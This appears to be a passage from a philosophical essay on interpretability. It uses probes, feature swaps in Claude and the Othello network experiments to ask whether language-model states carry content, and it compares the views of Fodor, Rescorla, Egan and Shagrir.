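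I think Geiger, Harding and Icard are right to test explanations on new cases, but this may not catch every parasite. The imaginary link between gender and verbs is easy to expose, because the model still writes "is" after an unaltered sentence about a woman. Suppose instead that the idle neuron recorded whether the subject was singular or plural. The model's ordinary behaviour would then fit the hypothesis that it uses this neuron to choose the verb, and the swaps would work on new sentences too. Researchers could discover that the neuron was idle only by removing it and seeing that nothing changed.

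The match in the trained same-or-different network is harder to explain away like this. An idle record of whether the second pair matched would have to be combined with a direction that could change the answer. Moving one way along that direction would have to give "yes" if the first pair matched and "no" if it didn't, and moving the other way would have to do the reverse. A direction with those effects would already do much of what *B*₂ does in the circuit.

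## Changing what a language model represents

Language models have many tasks, unlike the small networks that judge sameness. Researchers knew in advance what a sensible method for judging sameness would look like. Grzankowski (2024) argues in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* that it is a mistake to judge what language models represent by what they write. He mainly criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave the language model GPT-4 tests based on those psychologists use with people and animals, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

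### Getting the right answer in the wrong way

When a child passes a psychologist's test, we already know that her brain is much like an adult's and has the same evolutionary history, so we can reasonably suppose that she passes for the same reason an adult does. We have no such knowledge about a language model, which runs on silicon and has learned from an enormous amount of text. It may produce the same answers by quite different means.

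Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. When someone asked him for 7 × 2, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators varied who asked the questions and who was present, and found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was responding to people's small, unintentional movements.

The investigators exposed Hans by observing more of his behaviour, but this will not always work. Ned Block imagined a computer that stores a sensible reply for every stage of every possible conversation. It could chat about anything, but only by looking up each reply.

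Grzankowski also gives a real example, which resembles the task about Juana and Kristi. When GPT-2 Small, an early language model, is given a sentence that says John and Mary went to the shops and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", it continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) traced the parts of the network responsible and found that, roughly, they find the names, discard any that has occurred twice and write the one that is left. This procedure is simpler than representing who is giving and who is receiving. Someone who knew no English could follow it, and would still write "Mary" if the sentence ended "John looked in the mirror and saw".

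Grzankowski holds that a thinking system must handle its symbols at least partly because of what they mean. In an example he borrows from Fred Dretske, a soprano sings a word that means love and the note shatters a glass. The word's meaning plays no part in breaking the glass, which would have shattered even if the same sound had meant something else. To explain how meaning could affect what a machine does, Grzankowski adopts Dretske's account of learning and suggests that training might connect a network's states to its outputs because of what the states indicate.

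He mentions Rescorla only in a note, where he suggests that Dretske's structuring causes may not be very different from ordinary ones, because we can use both to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Rescorla, however, is concerned with the later steps of a computation, not with how a system came to work as it does. To find out what one of a network's states does now, researchers have to change that state while the network is running.

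### Why reading a state is not enough

Researchers often begin by training a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. For example, they might record the activation vector *h* as a model processes each of a set of Spanish and French sentences. The probe then learns a list of weights *w* for which *w* · *h* is positive for Spanish sentences and negative for French ones. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about the language.

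A probe can read information from a language model without showing that the model uses it. Similarly, we can read a tree's age from its rings, but the rings do not determine when the tree flowers. A probe could even read a neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but affects nothing.

A powerful probe may compute information that the network itself does not. Suppose a network only stores the list of moves in a board game. The probe could learn to compute the pieces' positions from that list, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the network keeps track of the board. They can test this conclusion by changing the internal state that the probe reads and checking whether the network's output changes to match.

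### From Texas to California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made changes of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model their company, Anthropic, released in 2024. When they gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

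A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled each feature by looking at the pieces of text that activated it, and grouped features with related labels. By tracing how the groups affected one another, they found a path from Dallas to Texas, and another on which Texas and "capital" together led to "Austin". They also found signs of a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

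Because the second network imitates Claude imperfectly, the researchers tested these paths in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, Claude continued with words that were not capitals.

For the swap, they first ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude wrote "Sacramento". In the notation for interventions,

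answer(do(features = Texas group), *b*) = "Austin",

answer(do(features = California group), *b*) = "Sacramento",

where *b* includes the model's weights and the prompt, which still mentions Dallas. This is like an interchange intervention, except that the researchers transferred only the features they had labelled and chose how strongly to activate them. They tried other places too, and had to activate the features more strongly for places that were not American states.

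A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the answer "Sacramento". But the result doesn't prove that Claude first identifies a state and then looks up its capital. Perhaps the California features make all Californian answers more likely, and the request for a capital narrows these to Sacramento.

It is also only one example, which the researchers chose because it worked. They say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

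### The Othello experiments

Researchers had already changed a network's inner states in this way in a simpler setting. Li and colleagues (2023), whose work Grzankowski discusses, trained a network on records of games of Othello, each a list of squares such as "A1" or "E3". Players capture discs by trapping them between their own, so the legal moves depend on where the discs already are on the board. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, but the network became very good at predicting legal moves.

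Li and colleagues found that probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations. Only non-linear probes succeeded, however, so the probes might have been computing part of the board state themselves. The researchers therefore altered the activations as if changing a disc on the board, and let the network continue. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board.

Earlier researchers had described the squares as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the network instead recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which explains why simple linear probes had failed. Let *s* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

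| *s* | *t* | Colour of the disc | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black | *a* + *b* |
| −1 | −1 | black | −*a* − *b* |
| 1 | −1 | white | *a* − *b* |
| −1 | 1 | white | −*a* + *b* |

The two sums for black discs average zero, and so do the two for white discs. So no cut-off can put both black sums on one side and both white sums on the other, whatever weights *a* and *b* we choose. A linear probe therefore cannot detect colour, though it can easily detect *s*.

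Grzankowski compares this with the long debate over whether a frog's visual state represents flies, food or small dark things. Biologists have made progress on such questions by designing more specific experiments, and he expects the same to happen with networks.

### One swap and many questions

In July 2026 Anthropic published a much larger set of swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Gurnee and colleagues looked for states that a model could put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the direction in the space of activations that tends to make the model write that word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts, so a direction can be active even when the model is not about to write the word.

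For example, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It answered "8", and in its middle layers the direction for "spider" was active, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained that word. They then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If *V* contains the two directions and *c* the amounts of each, the new state is

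*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*),

where σ swaps the two amounts. Suppose the directions are at right angles, and the state has 3 units of "spider", 1 of "ant" and 5 of something else. The swap changes (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). Claude now answered "6".

The researchers repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to fit the replacement in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

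Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a single swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had kept a separate record of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one of these answers.

In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, however, only 76 of 192 such swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures occurred where the original direction had been only weakly active. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other part of its activity, or the directions for number words may not match the way it represents numbers.

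Another experiment shows why probes can mislead. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations while it read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name the language | Spanish | French |
| name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
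| say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the researchers could read "Spanish" from the model's activations about equally often whether the model was answering questions about the language or continuing the text. But the swap affected only some tasks. The model evidently also keeps track of the language in some other way, which it uses to continue the passage. The state the researchers changed still passes Woodward's test, because changing it altered some answers.

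### A rival explanation

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes his team's attempt to repeat some of the experiments on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The swaps between languages worked, but those involving poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because the model was weaker or because the team had made mistakes.

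Nanda considers another explanation of the swaps that involve an intermediate step. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. Champagne might activate a general direction for French things, while the request for a capital activates a direction for capital cities. The two might add up to "Paris" without the model first identifying France and then looking up its capital. In that case, replacing "France" would be an indirect way of replacing "Paris".

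On this hypothesis, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well at the same depth in the network. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate item took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer, so Nanda thinks the hypothesis is unlikely for Claude. But in Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate item, possibly because the questions were too easy. We therefore have good evidence of two steps in Claude models but not in Qwen models.

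### Water, orange juice and Sacramento

In Rescorla's example, we stipulate that the woman comes to want orange juice instead of water while her beliefs stay the same. The experimenters changed Claude's activations, but they had to hypothesize, rather than stipulate, that the new activations represented California. This hypothesis predicted that Claude would answer "Sacramento", which it did.

The swap changed a vehicle, so the vehicle objection applies to it as it does to the woman's desire. But with Claude, unlike with the woman, researchers can try many vehicles that supposedly have the same content and see whether the differences between them matter.

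Gurnee and colleagues did this with 90 prompts. To find how a model represents China when no one has named it, they averaged its activations over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it. They then split this average into a small part made of directions for words and a much larger remainder. Swapping only the small part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the relevant word directions. So a small part of the activity associated with an unnamed concept has most of the effect, and we can transfer that part between prompts with different wording.

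The swapped state can also be wrong, which is a requirement for having content. Dallas is not in California, and we would expect someone who thought it was to answer "Sacramento" by mistake. But we can call the inner state mistaken only if it is supposed to represent where Dallas is, which depends on whether its content is the model's own.

The experiment is less natural than the thought experiment in one respect. A person can come to want juice in the ordinary way, but no normal run of the model combines Dallas with strongly active California features. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced a request for an opposite with a request for a synonym, they had to activate the new features at six times their normal strength. A state that extreme might affect the output by a route the model does not normally use.

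### Four accounts of the same answer

Fodor, Rescorla, Egan and Shagrir developed their views mainly to explain minds and simple machines, but we can also apply them to the capital-city swap. All four views are consistent with Claude writing "Sacramento", so the result alone does not favour any of them.

| View | What makes the model write "Sacramento" | What the content does |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | the form of an inner symbol | appears in a law that the symbol's form implements |
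| Rescorla | the activations, and also their content if it is the model's own | may affect the later steps |
| Egan | the function that the network computes from the new vector | helps people see how the computation answers their question |
| Shagrir | a computation that the activations carry out | helps settle which computation that is |

Fodor could treat the direction for a word as the form of an inner symbol. Gurnee and colleagues found each direction by its tendency to make the model write a particular string of letters, and someone who didn't know what the string meant could have done the same. But to predict that replacing "spider" with "ant" will change "8" to "6", we need to know that the strings stand for animals and how many legs those animals have. Fodor can accept this, since his psychological laws mention content.

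A language of thought also needs grammar. The method lists active words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not the relations between them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model may represent such relations. Fodor's view would gain support if researchers found that a model used the same internal parts to represent that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John, and if they could swap the roles of those parts.

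Rescorla might say that Claude has only derived intentionality, and deny that content makes any difference to its answer. If Claude does have content of its own, he could say that the swap changed that content by replacing a symbol for Texas with a symbol for California. The experiments with several languages give some support to sorting the model's states by content. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude normally answers with the Chinese for "big". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", Claude answered with the Chinese for "long".

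Fodor can reply that the inner symbol belongs to neither English nor Chinese and has a form of its own. A better test would be to find two quite different patterns for California that researchers could swap in any prompt without changing the answer. Fodor might call them one symbol, but he would then have to explain what makes them the same symbol without mentioning California.

For Egan, the important fact is that the network maps one vector to "Austin" and another to "Sacramento". The formula for the swap contains no reference to spiders or ants. She can add that one vector normally occurs when the text concerns California, because her theory proper includes such facts. The Spanish experiment shows that knowing when a vector occurs is not enough to predict what the model does, since the same direction was active in every task but guided only some of them. Egan can also include facts about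 what each state affects, but a critic will reply, as with edges, that she is then describing content under another name. These experiments can't settle that disagreement, because both sides expect the same results.

On Shagrir's view, content would help determine which computation explains the answer only through how it groups the activations. It would matter that prompts about Dallas and Houston put the model into states that count as the same, and that a prompt about Oakland puts it into a state that counts as different. If the activations represented governors instead but were grouped the same way, the computation would not change.

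To support this view, researchers would need two computational descriptions that predict the same result for every intervention, where only content gives a reason to prefer one. Nanda's two explanations of "Paris" don't meet this requirement, because they predict different results at different depths. Researchers can rule out more descriptions by making more swaps, without appealing to content, though some will always remain if we allow complicated enough translations.

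### Using a label to predict new cases

Someone who knew all of Claude's weights could calculate the effect of any change to its activations without using the word "California". But they would have to do a new calculation for each prompt to know what to expect. With a label such as "California" or "China", they could guess the answers to questions that nobody has tried yet.

Some labels also apply across languages. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "opposite" in English, French and Chinese prompts with features for "synonym" from an English prompt. Each time, Claude gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. We would expect this if the features represented the relation between words with the same meaning, but not if they only recorded the English word "synonym".

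The same researchers found a feature that Claude uses to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It was also active when Claude had to predict the year of publication in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The last digit was the one expected from the new feature's label, since 9 + 9 = 18, even though the reference contained no written sum.

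Claude estimated the rough size of the total along one path while working out the last digit along another, then combined the results. Its own explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, so asking it how it adds would have been a poor way to find the label.

A wrong label can fit every case researchers have tested and still fail in a new one. Suppose researchers had studied the Othello network only on Black's turns and had labelled a direction "black". Their swaps would have worked as expected. But on White's turns, the same change would make the network treat the disc as white, because the direction means that the disc belongs to the player about to move.

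A swap can fail even when the label is correct, because the change may be too weak or the network may hold the same information elsewhere, as Claude does when it continues a Spanish passage. Nanda also warns that the directions Gurnee and colleagues use are approximate, so a swap may leave part of the old concept in place and introduce errors. Researchers therefore need to test a label on several tasks and use more than one method to find the states it describes.

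Grzankowski gives an example in which the right label would matter a lot. Two models assess mortgage applications, and both have turned down every Hispanic applicant. One model responds to a strange property that has nothing to do with finance but happens to coincide with being Hispanic. The other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it to decide. Grzankowski thinks the bank should shut down both models, but that only the second is racist.

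The bank could not use past decisions to tell the two models apart. But it could look in each model for a state that seems to represent ethnicity and change it, leaving the rest of the application as it was. This should alter only the second model's decisions. The bank could also test both models on invented Hispanic applicants who lack the strange property. If the labels are right, only the second model will turn them down.
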